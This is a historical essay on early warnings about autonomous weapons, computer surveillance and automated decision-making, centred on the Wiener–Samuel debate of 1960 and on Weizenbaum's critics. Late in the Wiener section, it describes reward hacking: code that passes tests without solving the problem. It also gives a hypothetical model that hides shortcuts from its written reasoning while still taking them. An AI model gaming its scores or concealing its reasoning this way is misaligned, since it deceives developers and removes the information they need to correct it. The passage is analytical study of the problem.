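# Early Warnings about Autonomous Weapons, Surveillance and Automated Decisions

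## The three concerns and how their early history can be studied

Autonomous weapons, computer surveillance and automated decision-making are among the main subjects of today's debate on governing artificial intelligence, but people argued about each of them decades before machine learning came into wide use. Between 1907 and the mid-1990s, diplomats, scientists, legislators, government auditors and programmers warned about weapons that fire without a human decision, computers that hold files on whole populations, and programs that decide cases by fixed rules.

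In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, navies laid mines on a large scale for the first time. A contact mine explodes when a ship strikes it. Many of these mines broke from their moorings and drifted down the coast of China, a neutral country, into waters full of fishing and trading boats. According to the historian Richard Dunley's *Mines*, China's delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that they had killed between five and six hundred civilians. The conference went on to adopt some weak limits on such mines.

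The surveillance case began with a plan to help economists. In 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, proposed a national data centre that would gather federal agencies' computer tapes and open them to researchers. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes how members of Congress and newspapers came to fear that the plan could lead to a secret file on every citizen. Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who chaired the House hearings of July 1966, objected that a computer "neither forgives nor forgets" (quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*). The government never built the centre.

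The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, used a routine example to explain automated decisions in *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976). A computer keeps count of the stock in a warehouse. When a request for goods takes the quantity on hand below a set level, the program issues a purchase order, which goes out without anyone reading it unless it exceeds $5,000.

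### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department used a similar definition in 2023, but Bächle and Bareis (2025) complain in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that such definitions settle less than they seem to. People apply the term to drones, unmanned ships, robot soldiers and even computer viruses, often without making clear in what sense these are autonomous. Dunley calls early naval mines the most basic form of autonomous weapon, and they do act with nobody present. But a mine "selects" its target only in the sense that it explodes under whatever hits it. If selection requires comparing possible targets, mines don't fit the definition.

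One way around the difficulty is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Stanford's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces a scale from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigned on military computing in the 1980s. The lowest level is a weapon whose operator touches the controls. The next is a weapon that a person steers from a distance, such as a remotely piloted aircraft. The level above that is a preprogrammed weapon, which carries out orders fixed in advance. A contact mine fits this level because it carries out a single fixed order.

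A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The arrangement can cover only part of a machine's work. In the warehouse program, an order for $6,000 waits for a clerk, but an order for $4,000 does not. GAO called this design "management by exception". Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much the clerk sees. The term "human in the loop" is now used very broadly, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to everything from lethal drones to cancer diagnosis. The paper adds that the law already plays a large part in determining whether a person stays in the loop.

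In the 1960s and 1970s, "data bank" meant a computerised store of records about people. Organisations had processed records by machine since the American census of 1890, as History News Network points out, but data banks alarmed people because of their speed and scale.

An automated decision is an action that a computer program starts without a person reviewing that case. GAO's auditors supplied their own name for this in 1976 because they found none in use. They excluded systems that only make recommendations, if a person reviews every one before anything happens. They also excluded systems that supply managers with information, and most mathematical models. Their definition therefore leaves out a program even if a tired official approves a hundred of its recommendations an hour, although in practice the program may decide nearly every case.

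### Written rules and learned patterns

Most early critics of computers had in mind rule-based programs, which decide by conditions people wrote in advance rather than by patterns learned from data. According to GAO, managers set the criteria for such a program, an analyst turned them into a logical structure, and a programmer turned the structure into instructions. The warehouse rule would take two lines: if stock on hand is below the reorder point, issue an order; if the order exceeds $5,000, hold it for review. Anyone who can read the program can find the reorder point and the $5,000 limit and dispute them.

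The builders of a system that learns might instead give it many thousands of past orders and a record of how each turned out. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts numerical values inside the system until its outputs fit the examples. No one writes down a reorder point, and a person who inspects the finished system may not find a line that states one.

Rule-based and learned systems can go wrong in different ways, and different people can find the faults. In rule-based systems, GAO traced bad decisions to faulty criteria, to code that failed to carry out sound criteria, and to input data that was missing, wrong or out of date. A good rule could also become a bad one if circumstances changed and nobody rewrote it. Investigators can check a document for each of these faults, and can usually ask a person. In a learned system, the fault may lie in the training examples, and fixing it may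 require retraining. A learned system may also rely on something nobody meant it to use, whereas a rule-based program ignores everything left out of its rules.

The present debate is largely about systems that learn their rules from data. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) ties the current anxiety to machine-learning tools that officials use in welfare, employment and bail. A complaint from 1976 about a badly chosen rule therefore applies to these tools only in part, but the complaint that nobody looked at the case still applies.

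Early warnings usually concerned machines that followed fixed rules, but there was at least one prominent exception. By the early 1950s, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded and named cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, was writing about machines that learn. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener also warned of grave harm to human security if commanders let game-playing computers set military strategy.

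### What joins the three concerns

In all three cases, critics saw a device take over a decision from a person, or feared that it would. A gunner who sees a fishing boat can hold fire, and a clerk who sees an absurd order can put it aside. The mine and the warehouse program act without a person there to make that choice. The device also replaces human judgment with a crude test. The mine responds to contact with a hull, whatever flag the ship flies, and the program compares two quantities.

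The person affected has no way to answer back. A Chinese fisherman could not stop a mine from exploding by explaining that his country was neutral. A mistaken purchase order does little harm to the supplier who receives it, but GAO found programs of the same general kind sending monthly payments to veterans, and it noted that bad automated decisions could harm individuals.

The data centre fits this pattern least well. Its sponsors wanted statistics, and the centre would not have made decisions about individuals. Gallagher accepted that the sponsors did not intend to compile dossiers. According to Kraus, he worried about what the centre might become under pressure to add more and more information about individuals. The risks he listed were errors in the data, technical malfunctions, misuse by staff, misuse through remote access and breaches of confidentiality. In that future, officials would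 judge people by files that might be wrong. Some commentators proposed letting people inspect their own records, which would have given them a chance to reply.

The table lists the main episodes in chronological order. It ends in 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems.

| Year | Concern | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Weapons | The Hague peace conference adopts limited rules on automatic contact mines |
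| 1948 | Automation in general | Wiener's *Cybernetics* warns of the power of computers joined to sensors and motors |
| 1954 | Weapons | Wiener's revised *The Human Use of Human Beings* warns against letting game-playing computers set strategy |
| 1965 | Surveillance | A Social Science Research Council committee proposes a national data centre |
| 1966 | Surveillance | A House subcommittee holds hearings on the computer and privacy |
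| 1968 | Weapons | The US Air Force uses electronic sensors to find targets on the Ho Chi Minh Trail |
| 1974 | Surveillance | Congress passes the Privacy Act |
| 1976 | Decisions | GAO reports on federal programs that act without human review |
| 1978 | Decisions | France restricts decisions that rest only on automated processing |
| 1979 | Weapons | A test scenario in US warning computers produces a false report of a Soviet missile attack |
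| 1983 | Weapons | Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility incorporates |
| 1988 | Weapons | The US cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis combat system, shoots down an Iranian airliner |
| 1995 | Decisions | The European Union requires member states to grant a right against some decisions made only by computer |
| 1996 | Decisions | Friedman and Nissenbaum publish their analysis of bias |

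### Kinds of evidence

The record of these episodes is mixed, and a reader should not ask the same thing of every part of it.

- A theoretical argument, if its premises hold, establishes that a design can produce a certain harm, though not how often it will.
- Treaty records establish what governments argued for and what they were willing to sign.
- From field records one can learn how a weapon or sensor performed in use, as its owners measured it.
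- Incident reports establish the order of events in a single failure.
- Expert assessments are good evidence of what informed people believed at the time, and of their reasons.
- Official inquiries establish what agencies and witnesses would admit under questioning.
- Audits establish that particular errors occurred in particular systems. GAO, for instance, found no central list of automated programs, sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies that used computers heavily, and could not say how many such programs the government ran.
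- A statute establishes what a legislature required or prohibited. Whether anyone complied is a separate matter.
- Surveys establish how a sample of people answered a question put in certain words.
- Experiments can establish that one thing caused another, under the conditions of the test.

### Anticipation and influence

Many of the old warnings closely resemble current ones, but the resemblance doesn't show that the current debate came from them. An argument anticipated a later one if it made much the same point earlier, which two dated texts are enough to show. It influenced the later one if the later author took something from it, directly or through other people. Showing influence therefore requires evidence of how the idea reached the later author.

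Similarity between two ideas is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because people often reach the same idea separately. Merton (1963) observed in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that scientists working independently have made thousands of similar discoveries. People who face similar machines will probably raise similar objections independently.

The British historian Quentin Skinner pressed the point much further in *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (Skinner, 1966), where he examined the two ways historians usually support a claim of influence. One is to rely on the later writer's own word. Skinner replied that such a writer may have picked up the idea from someone in between, may be naming a famous source to borrow its prestige, or may be hiding a less respectable one. The other is to compare the texts and then look for contact. A historian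 who thinks Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke would try to show that Locke owned Hobbes's books, had read them and wrote about them. A sceptic can still answer that the resemblance is chance, or that Locke found the idea in some third writer. Finding more resemblances does not fully solve the problem, since a perfect match would be evidence of copying, which is not what historians usually mean by influence. Skinner also argued that calling one text an echo of another tells us only that the observer, on reading one, thought of the other. He concluded that historians who trace influences are reduced to "betting and guessing".

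Three years later Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, attacked the search for anticipations as well. One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer whom scholars had credited with a doctrine of the separation of powers because of some remarks, taken from Aristotle, about rulers and legislators. The historical argument behind the modern doctrine appeared some two centuries after his death, so he cannot have meant to contribute to it. The same caution applies to the delegates of 1907, who were discussing neutral shipping and had no view on artificial intelligence. If we say they anticipated a modern argument, we are describing a resemblance they could not have seen.

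Skinner's test for influence is to check whether the later writer knew the earlier work, whether he or she could have found the idea elsewhere, and whether he or she might have reached it alone. Skinner thought Hobbes's supposed influence on Locke failed this test. The Finnish scholar Markku Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, likewise judged intellectual influence practically impossible to prove. Historians who applied the test in full would have to give up a great deal of ordinary history, and perhaps no evidence could ever rule out that a writer reached an idea alone. The test is still useful as a list of things to look for.

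The literature on early computing often shows that two thinkers had similar ideas without showing that one influenced the other. Bynum finds striking similarities between Wiener and Aristotle but says plainly that there is no evidence Wiener built on him. Bynum also credits Wiener with founding the ethics of information technology, but mostly connects him to his successors by similarity of method. Walter Maner, who created a university course in computer ethics, came to the subject in the mid-1970s after noticing in his medical ethics classes that computers made old problems worse. James Moor argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", new possibilities for which no rules exist. Wiener clearly came before both men, but that does not make him their source. Dunley traces the question of humans in the loop back to the mines of 1904–5 and makes a good case that the problem is the same.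 To show that the old dispute shaped the modern one, a historian would have to find evidence of its influence in the papers of the modern negotiators.

Government records sometimes document influence better than philosophers' writings do. In 1974, the year Congress passed the Privacy Act, a Senate subcommittee published a study of federal data banks that reviewed testimony given in 1966 on the national data centre. This use of the testimony is good evidence that the earlier dispute influenced the study. Its influence on the Act is harder to isolate. Kraus notes that the data centre became linked with other privacy disputes, including those over psychological testing and illegal wiretaps, and these might have led Congress to a similar law without the data centre dispute.

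## Wiener and Samuel on machines that pursue the wrong goal

In 1960 two American scientists argued in the journal *Science* about whether people can lose control of a machine they have built. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in May that they can, because a fast machine may carry out the wrong purpose before anyone understands what it is doing. His chief evidence was a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it, IBM researcher Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in September that a machine has no purposes apart from its programmer's. *How AI Can Be a Force for Good* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2018) cites both articles in dating the ethical debate on AI as a new form of agency to the 1960s.

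Ten years before he warned about the machine's speed, Wiener wrote in answer to a French reviewer that the danger came from the people who would own the machine.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in October 1948. On 28 December, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about a "governing machine" (*machine à gouverner*). The review appeared before France had a computer in the modern sense, and the historian Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts it among the earliest reactions to the book in the general press.

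The French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Dubarle's text in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle began with machines that engineers had built or could soon build. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a plane would be a moment later, even though its pilot knew that gunners were firing at him. A chess machine could choose a favourable move. Dubarle argued that government is also a kind of game, with many players, a mass of data and incomplete rules. A machine might therefore collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and predict how a situation would probably develop. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field. Without using violence, it could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

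Dubarle also saw a serious obstacle, because people react to each result and their reactions change the rules of the game. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. He could find only two conditions under which predictions would hold steady: either most people are ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or they willingly leave their decisions to a privileged few. Anyone who wants the machine to work therefore has a reason to keep the public passive.

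In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length. He feared that some people would use governing machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that such a machine would rule on its own account, since it had less than a thousandth of the independent purpose of a human being. He thought political leaders could also increase their control without any machine, through techniques just as narrow and indifferent to human possibility. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) presents the passage as a warning about AI from before the term existed. In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener added that both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of a sort, made up of officials who applied game theory mechanically.

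It is hard to tell how far Dubarle's idea spread. Triclot argues that the governing machine, without Dubarle's fears about it, became one of the main French ideas of what computers are for. Dubarle later joined the French circle for cybernetic studies and worked with operations researchers. In October 1980 *Le Monde* printed an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, who called the state's computer files "governing machines". Kalfon wrote that such machines make their owners more effective without making them wiser, which is close to Wiener's answer. He named neither Wiener nor Dubarle, so the similarity is only weak evidence that he drew on either of them.

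In his answer to Dubarle, Wiener described a machine that does what its owner wants and harms other people. In the same chapter, he also argued that a machine could harm its owner. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes on a talisman for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that a decision machine that cannot learn will carry out requests just as literally, while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he had similarly argued that machines would do what people asked for, which might differ from what people ought to have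 asked for.

### The argument of 1960

The earlier versions lacked a working example of a machine that learned. In the 1954 edition, Wiener still thought it was too early for a chess machine built on learning principles. By December 1959, when he gave the Chicago lecture that became the *Science* article, IBM had a checkers program that learned.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion he said people draw from this, that they can always step in and change what the machine is doing. He argued against both in stages.

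**Learning.** A simple game-playing program gives each possible move a score. It might add up terms such as these:

score = (a × pieces gained) + (b × freedom to move) + (c × control of the board)

If the programmer fixes the weights a, b and c, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent soon learns how to trick it. A learning program stops from time to time to find the weights that best separate its past wins from its losses, then plays on with them. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that he had given his program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a move. After eight or ten hours of machine play, the program could play better than he could.

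Wiener wrote that Samuel's checkers program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of training, and concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of the person who made them. The program's tactics and the weights behind them could surprise its author. Wiener acknowledged that the program was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent and that chess programs played only at a fair amateur level.

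**Speed.** Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But this may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task, and then their criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

A switch that stops the machine helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles may be healthy, but they send back no signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. An operator with a working switch but no timely information is in a similar position.

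Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot intervene effectively, they should check beforehand that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a colourful imitation of it. Later retellings tend to omit the condition that people cannot intervene. It matters because a wrong purpose does little damage in a machine that waits for approval before each step, provided that the person approving understands the step.

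Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He had refused to help with missile work in 1947, and he expected that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to push the button. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. Its programmers would have to use war games, as staff colleges do with officers, and someone would have to write the rules for deciding who had won. If those rules awarded points for destroying enemy bases but deducted too few for losing one's own cities, the machine could learn a strategy that won on points and destroyed the country it was supposed to defend.

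In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to perform better by some "criterion of merit". Such learning does not change the criterion, so more training on the faulty war game would only make a machine better at winning on points.

The 1960 article also compares the machine to a slave. Wiener wrote that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, but they cannot fully have both. He imagined clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison implies that a machine, like a slave, could have wishes of its own that conflict with its master's. The rest of the article does not need this claim, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have such wishes.

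### The bottle factory

Wiener's most useful illustration is of a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum production and learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. By then, a huge stock of unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. Wiener gave no quantities, so the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000. The stock then grows by 4,000 bottles a day. If the owner first checks the warehouse after 180 days, he finds 4,000 × 180 = 720,000 unsold bottles. The plant has worked perfectly the whole time and has followed its instruction exactly.

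The size of the loss depends on the daily surplus and the delay before anyone looks. If the owner checks after 30 days, he finds 120,000 surplus bottles. Suppose he then buys faster equipment and the plant makes 100,000 bottles a day, while sales stay at 6,000. The surplus is now 94,000 a day, and after 180 days there are almost 17 million bottles in stock. To keep the loss to the original 720,000, he would have to notice the problem within about seven and a half days. The arithmetic illustrates Wiener's point that when a machine gets faster, people must supervise it more quickly to keep the loss from growing.

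The owner can inspect the warehouse every day. He can also install an automatic cut-off that halts the line when the stock reaches 50,000 bottles, which acts as fast as the machine does but requires somebody to have foreseen the problem. Or he can follow Wiener's advice to get the purpose right and give the plant a better goal, such as making only as many bottles as customers order. This last remedy is indispensable only where the others fail.

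A fixed instruction and a late inspection are enough for a wrong goal to ruin the factory's owner, even though the factory does not learn and has no wishes.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer has also specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

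Samuel kept to this view in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article for *Fortune*, gave Samuel's reasoning in more detail. Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and machines that would design more powerful machines. He maintained that people would first have to show the machine how to proceed, which would require them to understand the task better than they already did, so their control would grow with their understanding. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

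In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back at a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener said that the machine's dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. Samuel approved of that paper, but he thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that most of his fears had proved unjustified.

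### Where they disagreed

The two men accepted the same facts about the checkers program, and much of their disagreement was about what "put in" means. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the list of features and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but not the final weights, because he did not know them. He did put them in if the phrase covers everything that follows from a programmer's instructions. But in that sense the statement is true of every program, and we cannot use it to judge whether the programmer can foresee what the program will do. If "put in" covers only what the programmer knew, the checkers program is a counterexample.

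Samuel seems to have had the broader sense in mind. He told Burck that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, by doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel found this reassuring. Wiener could have agreed with the description, but the difference in speed worried him, because a person who needs years to follow an analysis cannot correct it in the few seconds before the machine acts on it.

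Wiener and Samuel also talked past each other about the will. Samuel argued that a machine has none, which may well be true, but the bottle factory example doesn't depend on the machine having one. The owner intended maximum production and specified it in advance, exactly as Samuel said must happen, and still went bankrupt. Wiener is partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he wrote of clever slaves and of the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind. A reader could fairly take him to mean that machines would want things, and Samuel's reply to that part of the article is strong. Even the genie in Samuel's rebuttal came from Wiener, who had used such tales mainly to make the opposite point, that magic in stories is dangerous because it takes wishes literally.

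Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people must understand what they build. Samuel thought that nobody could instruct a machine in a task without first understanding the task better than the machine would. Wiener thought that programming techniques could leave the designer without "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its results. Their disagreement was about how machines work, so later experience could settle it.

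Wiener and Samuel were closer on responsibility than the tone of their exchange suggests. Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are its programmer's implies that people must answer for what it does. Wiener had written in his book that anyone who throws this responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger of machines getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness".

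Wiener's article is theoretical, and it is weak as evidence because he described no actual machine that had harmed its owner by pursuing the wrong goal. His cases were fairy tales, a hypothetical war and a hypothetical factory. Burck made the same objection to two other critics of the time, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to judge anything. He wrote that such warnings came from supposition, not experience, and that experts were already studying the problem of speed. Samuel's 1981 verdict similarly rests on the fact that the disasters had not happened. But Wiener had said what would follow *if* people gave fast, irreversible powers to a machine with a badly chosen goal. Two decades without such a disaster are evidence against the view that one was near, but much weaker evidence against his conditional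 claim, at least until people build machines of the kind he described.

### The two arguments and current systems

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) credits Wiener's 1960 article with describing what AI researchers now call the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to human values that nobody can fully write down. There is also some evidence that Wiener influenced later research. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) records that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, went back to Wiener's observations when he questioned the basic assumptions of the field. Still, Russell and the many others who worry about alignment might have recognized the problem without Wiener.

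Wiener would have recognised the way developers now train models. A grading procedure scores the model's output, and training adjusts the model to raise its scores. The score stands in for good work, as points in a war game stand in for the national interest. Models sometimes learn to earn the score without doing the work as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. It provides real examples of machines pursuing the wrong goal, which Wiener lacked in 1960. Developers can still correct it when they notice it during training, so those cases do not bear out his fear that criticism would come too late.

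A hypothetical case comes closer to that fear. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever it mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. The penalty would then reduce only the talk of shortcuts, which is a "colourful imitation", in Wiener's phrase, of what the developers wanted. It would also remove some of the information they needed to notice that the shortcuts were continuing, much as in Wiener's comparison with ataxia.

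Samuel could reply that a model doesn't need a will to do any of this, and that people choose both the score and the penalty. That correctly explains where the fault comes from, but it is no reason to think the fault is harmless.

Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out that people have not put in, has held up less well. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into the formal language of Lean, a proof-checking program, but AlphaProof found the proofs, and Lean checked them. AlphaProof's makers had not put the proofs in, since the problems were new. They also didn't need to understand the problems better than the program did, although Samuel's 1964 position implies that they would.

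AlphaProof had learned by attempting a great many other problems and being scored on whether Lean accepted its proofs. It is difficult to describe this as showing the machine how to solve the new ones. A defender of Samuel can still say, correctly, that people supplied the training procedure and the mathematics the program practised on. But this uses "put in" in the broad sense, which does not help the makers predict what the program will do.

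These proofs do not support every point Wiener made either. His argument about speed applies to actions that people cannot undo, and a proof has no effect while people check it. The goal is also unusually exact, because a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the last.

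## Arguments over decisions a computer should never make

Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people could keep control of a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if a computer would often get them right. His examples included the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He was thinking of psychiatry partly because of a program he had written ten years before.

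### ELIZA and its users

*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, describes a program that let people hold a typed conversation with a computer in ordinary English. The program searched each sentence for keywords, and each keyword had rules for taking the sentence apart and reassembling the pieces into a reply. One of Weizenbaum's examples was "I am very unhappy these days". A rule for "I am" can move the words that follow it to the end of "How long have you been", which produces a sympathetic question. The rule would do the same with any other words after "I am", even if the resulting question made no sense.

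The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks into questions. Such a therapist can seem attentive without showing any knowledge of the world. Some users were hard to convince that they were not talking to a person. Weizenbaum's secretary asked to try the program and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum at first took the reactions of ELIZA's users calmly. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines. Five years later he was alarmed, and in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that most of the harm computers might do would come from the properties people attributed to them rather than from what the machines could actually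 do. He thought some scientists were making much the same mistake as ELIZA's users by taking lifelike behaviour for an explanation of the mind. He remarked of a computer model of paranoia that a plain typewriter resembles an autistic child because it doesn't answer questions, but that nobody learns about autism from a typewriter.

### Weizenbaum's three arguments

The book's main argument concerns human experience and respect. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to two premises and a conclusion:

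1. It is wrong to make anyone treat people as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He allowed that a computer might reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

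The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak. No judge fully understands a defendant either, and Weizenbaum himself had written in 1967 that absolute understanding is impossible. He needed to show that the task requires what the computer lacks. This is plausible for psychotherapy, if part of the treatment is being understood by another person, but much less so for choosing an antibiotic. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, also questioned the first premise, pointing out that we sometimes want officials to treat us as anonymous units, as when they count our votes.

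Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs doesn't depend on any view of human nature. His 1972 article contrasted programs based on explicit theories, such as Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics, with the many government and military programs that had no theory behind them. Unless Dendral or Mathlab had a bug, a user who disputed a result was disputing the chemistry or mathematics. In the second group, Weizenbaum had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched these systems together over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use.

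Weizenbaum thought Wiener had foreseen that people would rely on computer programs no one understands. He concluded that officials were making decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change those rules because a substantial alteration to such a program is likely to break it. As a result, responsibility had "altogether evaporated". When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but the Pentagon's systems had no author in that sense.

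He offered little evidence about those systems. His one documented accident was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in 1971. The accident shows that a small mistake can do a lot of damage, but a program that its makers fully understand can also contain such a mistake.

His third argument was about speech recognition, then a military-funded research field. According to *And finally …*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, the book presents it as an application that researchers ought to avoid because it might cost more than even a large hospital could afford, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and others might use it to monitor telephones. A government that relies on human listeners can monitor only a limited number of calls, and a machine that turns speech into text would remove that limit. Weizenbaum called the excuse that someone else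 would build it anyway "thoroughly immoral".

### The replies of McCarthy and Buchanan

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. Weizenbaum (1976) answered the review point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He wrote that McCarthy had wrongly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and had misread it as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people.

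McCarthy had a stronger case on psychotherapy. Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy saw no objection to a machine practising it if the machine cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that the harm done to the patient matters too. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, as he thought many surgeons had come to see everybody. Someone could investigate whether this happens to patients, but Weizenbaum gave no evidence that it does. McCarthy's challenge therefore answers the argument about experience and respect, at least where the task is to make someone well. It has less force in a courtroom, where people disagree about what would count as success.

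McCarthy objected to the suggestion that the Defense Department was paying for speech recognition research in order to snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum replied that he had never said so. He had written that the department saw the project as a step towards an automated battlefield, and that large organisations would use the result for snooping whatever its original purpose. He cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He concluded that the agency left out telephone calls only because of technical limits. McCarthy may have been right about the department's motives, but his objection did not address Weizenbaum's argument about later use.

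In his response, Weizenbaum records no objection from McCarthy to the argument about incomprehensible programs, but Buchanan did address it. He admitted that programs are hard to understand and called this "a great shortcoming". As a remedy, he argued that a competent manager should understand the basis of a program's decisions and be willing to override them, and that a program becomes less dangerous if it can display its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. Buchanan had a stake in the matter, since he had worked on Dendral and the medical program MYCIN, but his remedy is a good one for programs built like those. It was less useful for the Pentagon's patchworks, which had no line of reasoning to display.

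Buchanan was harder on Weizenbaum's advice to scientists. Weizenbaum wanted them to renounce projects with irreversible side effects they could not entirely foresee. Buchanan replied that this would rule out nearly all interesting research on energy, communication and transport. He was also disturbed that Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to do dangerous research. Buchanan argued that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons.

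### Moor's answer

Three years later, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) began by arguing that computers do make decisions. His example was Samuel's checkers program, which chooses its moves by arithmetic that a human player could also use, only more slowly. Moor thought the objection that people merely use computers to decide confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. He pointed out that a president still makes decisions even though Americans use the president to make them.

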